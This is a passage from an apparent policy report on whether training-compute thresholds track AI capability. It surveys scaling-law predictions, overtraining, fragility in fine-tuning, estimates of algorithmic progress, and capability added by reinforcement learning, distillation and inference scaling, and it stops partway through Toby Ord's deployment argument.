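Researchers use loss because it changes smoothly, even in models too small to do much. Regulators care about what a model can do, and loss predicts that well only when results are averaged across tasks. Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within 3.6% for their overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model, and to within 0.05% for a compute-optimal 6.9-billion-parameter model. Their predictions for single tasks were far less accurate. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by between 26% and 82%, depending on the training data. Overtraining can't explain those errors, since that model was compute-optimal.

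Krajewski and colleagues got better results for single benchmarks by leaving loss out. They argue that going from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy compounds the errors of both steps. Their formula predicts accuracy Q directly from parameters and tokens:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

It has the same form as the Chinchilla formula but without the E term, because they assume that a model with unlimited training could answer every question correctly. They held back their largest runs and all runs at 160 tokens per parameter to test the predictions, which were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points, or 6.4% in relative terms. So overtraining doesn't make benchmark scores unpredictable, at least up to eight times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters and for a developer who controls the data and method.

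Outsiders comparing different developers' models don't have that control. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) but different pretraining data. The data substantially changed how loss on general text related to loss on particular tasks, so two models with the same general loss can differ in what they do well. Bian and colleagues likewise found that models with similar loss scored differently on three common benchmarks, including HellaSwag.

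Some of these differences are noise. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on single tasks varied considerably between saved copies of the same model, especially when the model was small, although the broad trends mostly agreed with loss. Noise matters more for a law concerned with one ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, than for an average over many tasks. None of these experiments measured such an ability, and their small models would probably fail a test of it whatever their loss.

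### Equal size, different speed

Parameter count is an imperfect guide to how cheap a model is to run. Bian and colleagues found that models of equal size could differ by up to 3.5 times in latency, the time a user waits for a response. A model runs its layers one after another, but a chip can do much of the work within each layer in parallel. A model with a few wide layers therefore responds faster than one with many narrow layers and the same number of parameters.

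They trained three models of about a billion parameters on the same 30 billion tokens to test this:

| Layers | Width of each layer | Average task accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,048 | 52% | 3.61 seconds |
| 16 | 2,560 | 52% | 2.57 seconds |
| 12 | 3,072 | 52% | 1.96 seconds |

The fastest model was 1.8 times as fast as the slowest, with the same accuracy and about the same training compute. Cheap inference therefore doesn't always come from overtraining, and an outsider can't infer a model's size from its speed. In the researchers' survey of open models, MiniCPM-1B took longer to respond than Qwen2.5-14B, which has about fourteen times as many parameters. But they timed single requests on one chip, and the gaps could be different in a commercial service that handles many requests at once.

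### Fine-tuning after very long pretraining

Users normally get a model after post-training, but the loss experiments stop before that stage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its developers had published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these to follow instructions and chose the best learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each checkpoint separately.

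Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this decline "catastrophic overtraining".

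The effect is larger when expressed in compute. By the 6ND formula, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint took about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint half as much, yet they performed about equally well after fine-tuning. The second 1.5 trillion tokens doubled the compute total but brought no net benefit, so for this model and this kind of fine-tuning, the total overstated the gain from longer training.

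The same study found no such drop in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In the smaller model, the drop appeared at more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. Larger models may be more robust, or these may not have been trained long enough to show the drop. The results also depended on the type of fine-tuning. When the researchers taught OLMo-1B to work with images, its scores on image tasks kept improving with longer pretraining, but its scores on some text tasks fell.

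OLMo's developers lowered the learning rate gradually during pretraining, so its later checkpoints differed from earlier ones in learning rate as well as in tokens. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues trained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and brought the learning rate down to zero in every run. They then fine-tuned the models or added random noise to the parameters. With a fixed amount of noise or a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models with longer pretraining lost more of what they had learned. At first the gains from longer pretraining outweighed this damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the gains. Even with the best learning rate for each task, longer pretraining eventually worsened loss on general text for four of the six fine-tuning tasks.

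### Whether the number of tokens is to blame

Later work has reproduced this fragility, but researchers disagree about its cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining could make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on maths problems. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, found increasing damage in later checkpoints of several open models, but they attribute it to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. In their account, a lower rate lets the model settle where small changes to its parameters raise the loss steeply. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when the developers began to lower the rate.

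Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It also doesn't fully explain the controlled runs by Springer and colleagues, where models trained for longer were more fragile even though every model finished at a learning rate of zero. The two accounts are compatible if longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates.

Developers can reduce the damage, whatever its cause. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original study, reports over 80 pretraining runs with models of 20 to 150 million parameters. Under standard training, the models again became more fragile as the number of training tokens increased. The researchers then used a method that favours parameter values where small changes do little harm. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter,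 this cut the damage from fine-tuning on code by 80%, although the model's loss before fine-tuning was similar or slightly worse.

Another experiment applied the method to a billion-parameter model during a short extra phase of training, after its first 4 trillion tokens. This reduced the damage from maths fine-tuning by 31% and the damage from compressing each parameter to four bits by 40%. Developers use such compression to make inference cheaper, so fragility can also affect models that nobody fine-tunes.

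Changes to the fine-tuning help too. Rofin and colleagues found that lower learning rates preserved more of a model's earlier abilities. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), overtrained models lost less when the researchers switched gradually from pretraining data to instruction data, or kept mixing in some pretraining data. A regulator therefore could not apply the factor of two for OLMo-1B to other models as a fixed correction. These studies fine-tuned models on examples, and none tested reinforcement learning.

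Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that the choice of learning rate schedule can reverse the ranking of models after fine-tuning, even when their training compute is equal. They trained billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the compute-optimal amount, keeping the learning rate constant in one run and lowering it in the others. The 6ND formula gives each model the same total of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Before fine-tuning, the model with the constant rate had a loss 0.048 higher than the best of the others, which by the refit constants corresponds to nearly a factor of two in training compute. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.7 percentage points higher than the best of the others.

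## What data on released models show about compute and capability

Developers overtrain more heavily each year. Training compute still predicts benchmark scores fairly well across models whose compute differs by factors of hundreds, but it poorly predicts which of two models with similar compute is better. Better methods also increase the capability that a given amount of compute can produce, and most estimates put that gain well above the loss from growing overtraining. A fixed compute threshold therefore probably corresponds to more capability each year, though estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

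### How fast overtraining has grown

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42% a year relative to their compute-optimal size, or by half about every 15 months. He combined tables of models from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each model with figures for compute, parameters and tokens, he used the Chinchilla exponents to calculate the best size for its training compute, and divided the actual size by it. He then fitted a trend to these ratios by publication date.

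For a fixed amount of training compute, a model with 0.58 times the optimal parameters has 1.7 times the optimal tokens, so tokens per parameter, relative to the optimum, roughly triple each year. A developer who started with compute-optimal models and followed this trend for three years would end up with a fifth of the optimal parameters, five times the optimal tokens, and about 26 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

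For mixture-of-experts models, Ruiloba Portilla counted only the parameters used for each token, which he calculated as C/6D. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. Because the Chinchilla exponents come from dense models, part of the trend may reflect the spread of mixture-of-experts designs rather than longer training.

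The compute figures for most closed models are estimates by outsiders, and Ruiloba Portilla gives no margin of error for the 0.58. The direction of the trend is much more certain than its speed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say frontier models are trained at up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio, but give no data to support this.

Benchmark data show an even faster fall in model size. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each date, Puri selected the models that averaged above a given score on six benchmarks and recorded their 25th-percentile size (a quarter of them were smaller). For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

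Overtraining can explain only a small part of this fall, since a factor of 0.58 a year would make models at most 1.7 times smaller. The rest must come from sources such as better data, better methods and distillation. Some of it may not be real progress, because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks, as Puri acknowledges.

### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did the largest study of this question, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores came from the leaderboard that Puri used, which closed in March 2025. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on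 how much compute that takes.

Training compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Adding the release period and the developer raised the share to 53% for the full set. Fine-tuning probably accounts for some of the remaining variation. The leaderboard included 770 models built on 211 base models, and the researchers gave most versions the token count of their base model. Different versions of one base model can therefore have the same recorded compute but very different scores.

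The relationship also holds among models released at about the same time. Mertens and colleagues divided the models into three periods of nine months to a year and allowed the average score to differ between periods. With period and developer held constant, ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. By that estimate, a model that scores 30% after correction for guessing would score about 49% with ten times the compute. This effect did not change significantly over time.

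The effect of additional compute was smaller for models with more compute, which are the ones thresholds are meant to identify. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the lower half and by 0.47 in the upper half. A model scoring 30% would rise to about 56% at the lower-half rate and 41% at the upper-half rate. Each half had only 61 models, so these estimates are less certain than the overall one.

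Models trained with equal compute also differ widely in capability. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile, after allowing for developer and period. On a competition mathematics test, the factor was 186.

If the differences in efficiency follow a normal distribution, a rough calculation suggests that, of two models by the same developer from the same period, the one with twice the compute would score higher about 63% of the time. With ten times the compute, it would score higher about 87% of the time. Rankings across developers would be less reliable, because Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in average efficiency between developers. The largest, between Microsoft and a group of small developers, was a factor of about 60.

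Uneven overtraining probably causes part of this scatter, but by the scaling formula, even training at 100 times the optimal ratio raises the compute needed by a factor of only about 5.5. Differences in data, post-training and specialisation must explain much of the 41-fold spread.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored no better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, they rose by about 17 points, but with much more noise. On both tests, newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

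A single benchmark is useful only over a limited range of capability, because weak models all fail it and strong models all pass. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale covering 179 models. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date.

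Capability on this scale rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although the method builds the scale without compute data. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single method, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. For comparison, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above the original GPT-4. Some differences between models don't show up in a single number. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

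### Separating compute from better methods

Epoch AI notes in its work on benchmark correlations that general capabilities correlate strongly with both training compute and release date. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and developers improved their data and methods over the same years. Because the models with the most compute also tend to be the newest and best designed, these correlations don't show how much of the improvement compute caused.

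If compute grows fivefold in a year and better methods make each FLOP three times as effective, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute. Someone who plotted the capability of each year's best model against its training compute, ignoring the better methods, would attribute the whole 15-fold gain to the fivefold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, that overstates the effect of compute by about 70%.

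Comparing models from the same period removes much of this error, so the results from Mertens and colleagues are more informative than a simple chart. Some error remains because a developer may use the most compute on its most promising design, and its methods can improve within a period. Comparing models within one family, as Ho and colleagues did, controls for methods better, but few families have enough models with known compute.

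Compute figures are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Denain had no compute estimate for several leading models, including OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Mertens and colleagues took their estimates for large closed models from one website and describe them as very uncertain, but leaving these estimates out didn't change their main conclusions.

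Reasoning models could considerably change the relationship between training compute and capability. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. The best evidence on compute and capability comes mainly from open models without reasoning, but regulators are mostly concerned with closed reasoning models.

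### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much they reduce the training compute needed for a given result. If a new method needs a third of the compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP using it has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old method would need for the same result. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although the figures generally include the benefits of better training data.

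In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI produced the standard estimate of how fast the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. They fitted a scaling formula with a time trend to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

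The estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho accepts that this is false and cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by estimating the effect of compute first. For a model with capability C_m and training compute F, it uses

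C_m = k ln F + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the method. Ho and colleagues estimated k within the three Llama families, where the method stays the same, and got an average of 0.168. They then used it to calculate b for the most capable models over time, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The answer depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families gave annual factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the full range of uncertainty was 1 to 50.

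A simpler approach is to choose a capability level and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, did this with scores from Artificial Analysis in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Across capability levels, the required compute fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average, and the median was 16-fold. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, gave a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

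These trend lines often rest on very few models. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. The method also measures how little compute developers need to match a level that others have already reached, often with the help of distillation. The compute needed to reach a new level for the first time may fall more slowly.

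Ho's own best guess is a gain of about 10 times a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU. From this and similar comparisons among OpenAI's models, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

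Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly three to four times as effective each year. But nearly all of the gain came between their first and second periods, and none came between the second and third, so the annual average makes the change look steadier than it was.

They also found that the smallest compute total with which a major developer had reached 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold in that time, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it, and the total leaves out the larger model's training, so some of the apparent progress comes from that omission.

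Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at around three or four times a year, which can make the figure look more certain than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that some of these estimates concern training and others the price of inference, which would make their agreement mostly coincidence.

### Where the gains come from

The 2024 estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the 11 years it covered. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual improvements behind that gain. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

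Most of the improvements each raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined, they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the gains overlap considerably.

The researchers found much larger gains when they varied the amount of compute. The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, had a bigger advantage in larger training runs. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Adopting Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens improved it by another factor of 3.7, though overtraining loses some of that gain. With smaller improvements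 included, the total gain was a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 per year. The two large changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be a factor of only 20.

If an improvement helps more at larger scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary dense transformers stays at a factor of two.

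Switching to a better design gives a one-time increase in what 10^25 FLOP can achieve. After that, the measured advantage over the old design keeps growing only because developers train larger models, which does not affect a model that stays at 10^25 FLOP. A rate of improvement measured as frontier compute rises can therefore overstate how fast capability increases at a fixed threshold.

Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. They also ran no experiments on training data and did not cover post-training or anything after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for methods suited to larger runs. If compute growth slowed, developers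 might find more improvements that work at a constant scale.

To test the contribution of data directly, Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. From the 2019 combination to the 2025 one, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and did no post-training, so their rate is probably too low for modern models as a whole.

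They also suspect that careful data selection, one of the main sources of progress, helps heavily overtrained models less. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer who needs many trillions of tokens has to repeat it or accept lower-quality text.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

The table assumes that the European threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP for three years. It shows how much compute a developer using first-year methods would need to match a 10^25 FLOP run at the end of the third year.

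| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over three years | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small experiments | 1.57× | 3.9× | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated experiments | 2.1× | 9.3× | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | 2.7× | 20× | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, combined benchmarks | 6× | 216× | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10× | 1,000× | 1.0 × 10^28 |
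| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 216,000× | 2.2 × 10^30 |

Growing overtraining works in the opposite direction, because it raises the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If models start at the compute-optimal ratio and follow Ruiloba Portilla's trend for three years, the scaling formula gives an increase of about 2.4 times. If they start at ten times the optimal ratio, roughly where Llama 3 70B was in 2024, the compute needed rises by a further factor of six to seven over the same period. Overtraining therefore cancels an efficiency gain of 1.3 to 1.9 times a year.

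Under the lowest estimate, this penalty would offset most or all of the progress. After three years, a 10^25 FLOP run would be equivalent to 0.6–1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would hardly have moved. Under Epoch AI's best guess, the run would still be equivalent to more than 10^27 FLOP after a sevenfold penalty. The penalty should probably not be applied in full, because estimates based on released models already include the effects of overtraining. It applies in full only to the first two rows, where the researchers compared models trained at their compute-optimal ratios.

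The highest estimate, a gain of 60 times a year, is hard to believe over three years. It implies that a training run of 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP would then match what now takes 10^25 FLOP, and a single A100 chip running at top speed could complete that run in under two days. Gains this fast may be possible for a short time after a new capability appears, while other developers catch up, but they are a poor basis for a longer forecast.

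A realistic figure is probably between the third and fifth rows, so a model at the threshold would match one that once needed 20 to 1,000 times as much compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators have to lower a threshold as efficiency improves to keep it marking the same level of danger. Given these figures, they couldn't schedule these reductions in advance with any confidence.

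Some evidence suggests much less drift. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of the best models at each level of pretraining compute, using six benchmarks and about 7,000 models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026. On four of the benchmarks, the upper limit fitted to earlier models also described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising.

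This is compatible with rapid average progress if many developers were catching up with methods the best ones already had. The limit matters more than the average to a regulator who wants to know the most that a model with a given amount of pretraining compute might do. A fixed compute threshold could continue to correspond to about the same limit for some abilities but quickly become out of date for mathematics.

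## Capability added after pretraining

Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning can add far more capability than their share of training compute suggests. On some maths and science tests, early reasoning models scored as well as ordinary models would with about ten times as much training compute. All three methods rely on generating large amounts of text, which takes less compute with a small model. Overtraining by itself makes a compute total overstate capability, but it also allows sampling with less compute, which has the opposite effect. Under some conditions the two effects roughly cancel.

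### Reinforcement learning

To teach a model to reason, a developer gives a pretrained model a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions. The model attempts each problem several times, working step by step before it answers. The program rewards the correct attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make those attempts more likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model learns to reason for longer and gets more answers right.

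In an article written with staff from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI reports that 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, from 10% to 71%. This stage added only about 20% to the compute used to pretrain the base model.

In reinforcement learning, a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to learn from it, compared with about 6N per token in pretraining. Chips also run less efficiently in reinforcement learning. When Epoch AI estimates compute from chip-hours, it assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. Applying the pretraining rate to every chip-hour would overestimate the reinforcement learning compute by a factor of two at the midpoints of those ranges.

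Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent amount of training compute. The researchers fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, it would need about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across three maths and science tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so an ordinary model would need about eight times their training compute to match their scores on these tests.

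Part of that gain comes from longer thinking when the model is used. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which let the researchers separate the effect of longer thinking from that of training. The two contributed about equally, so training would account for roughly a factor of three in a tenfold gain. This estimate relies on the guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and the gain was small for creative writing and for guessing where a photograph was taken.

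### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used to add little to total training compute. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training for o1 probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. In 2025, it reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would catch up within months.

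Some developers seem to have reached that point. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) says that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Two companies don't establish an industry average, and most leading developers publish no breakdown. But when Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute, they assumed that fine-tuning took about 1% as much, and the reported figures for these two models are about 100% or more.

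As the share grows, compute totals may go from understating capability to overstating it. The first reasoning models gained a lot from little compute, so their totals understated their capability. Later increases may bring much less. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. If returns are this poor, a total that includes a very large amount of reinforcement learning could overstate capability. Grok 4 may be an example, since Ord found little sign that its roughly 10^26 FLOP of post-training had improved it much.

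Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how reliable this estimate is. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, and the slopes are estimated from a few data points. In another study, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, although at much smaller scales. Developers have probably also improved the problems they train models on since o1. The figure of 10,000 is best read as a rough description of one company's early reasoning models.

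### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model either learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token or trains on text that the teacher has generated. For reasoning models, this text consists of worked solutions, so the student doesn't have to find them by trial and error, which is the compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1 and for several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after training on its outputs:

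| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation of this kind can work with about 4 billion tokens of teacher-generated text. Generating the text takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32-billion-parameter student on it for one pass takes about 8 × 10^20. The total is about 1/4,000 of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the teacher's own training. This step gave the student most of its reasoning ability, but it would barely show up in a compute count, even one that included generating the text.

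A student's training-compute total understates what the student can do when it leaves out the teacher's training. Adding the teacher's compute would not solve the problem, because it would hide much of the difference between students. The 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter students would both have the same 4 × 10^24 FLOP added, although the smaller scores 29% on AIME and the larger 73%.

How much pretraining compute distillation saves depends on the ability measured. The distilled Qwen models matched ordinary models trained with several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. Epoch AI guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Distilled models often do worse at recalling facts, and developers may have tuned them to particular benchmarks. Small students also retain less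 of the teacher's ability, as the table shows. Distillation mainly helps developers catch up with an existing model, so some developer still has to train the teacher.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The gain from repeated attempts, one form of inference scaling, is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and somebody can recognise a correct answer. Its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

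1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 97% chance in 68. If its chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Most tests contain some problems that a given model essentially never solves, which is one reason scores stop rising with more attempts.

The next table shows which of these operations are counted in a typical compute total. It follows Epoch AI's practice of counting pretraining and post-training but not supporting work, such as generating training data.

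| Operation | Approximate FLOP per token | In the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 2 × the model's parameters | Yes |
| Updating the model on those attempts | 6 × the model's parameters | Yes |
| Training and running a separate model to score attempts | Depends on that model | No |
| Training a student on a teacher's outputs | 6 × the student's parameters | Yes |
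| Generating those outputs | 2 × the teacher's parameters | No |
| Training the teacher | 6 × the teacher's parameters | No |
| Reasoning and repeated attempts after release | 2 × the model's parameters | No |

The European count for the 10^25 threshold is broader and includes the compute used to generate training text that isn't public. The compute that narrower counts omit can be substantial. Generating training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, although Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

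### Why small models make these methods cheaper

Nearly every operation in the table uses compute in proportion to the model's parameter count. On the same chips, a developer with a smaller model can therefore generate more attempts in reinforcement learning, more text for distillation or longer reasoning for users.

Under the refit scaling constants, Llama 3 8B has the same predicted loss as a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters. Generating a trillion tokens would take 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP with the larger model and 1.6 × 10^22 with Llama 3 8B, about a quarter as much. If both models solved a hard problem in 5% of attempts, the compute for 16 attempts by the larger model would be enough for 68 by the smaller one. These are the two cases in the calculation above.

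Overtraining can thus indirectly make a compute total understate capability. The total includes the additional pretraining, but much of the work that this pretraining makes affordable either isn't counted or adds more capability per FLOP than pretraining did. This doesn't always happen, since a developer could sell the cheaper model at a lower price and generate no more text per task than before. But at least one leading developer seems to have combined a smaller model with more post-training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives this as the reason GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

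Generating text is also becoming cheaper for other reasons. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cheapest model able to reach each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's combined index, multiplying its price per token by the tokens it used. The cost of a given score fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average was 32,000, or 27 without one score level distorted by the expensive o1. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a much slower fall, by a factor of five to ten a year, on knowledge, reasoning, maths and software tests, and Epoch AI gives the same range. In one of Epoch AI's examples, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025. That December it took 5 million and cost about a third as much. The lower range seems more plausible as a lasting trend. It still concerns prices, which also fall when chips improve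 or companies compete harder, so it overstates the decline in the number of operations.

### Ord's argument about deployment

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025, revised October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known argument that these changes undermine compute thresholds. He addresses inference after release and inference during training separately.

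The part about deployment has three premises:

- Larger pretraining runs had begun to bring disappointing gains, perhaps because good training data was running out, so developers would put more of their new compute into inference.
- Inference can substitute for pretraining. On the evidence Ord had, ten times more inference often helped as much as three to ten times more pretraining. His rule of thumb counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 orders of pretraining.
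- Thresholds count training compute only.

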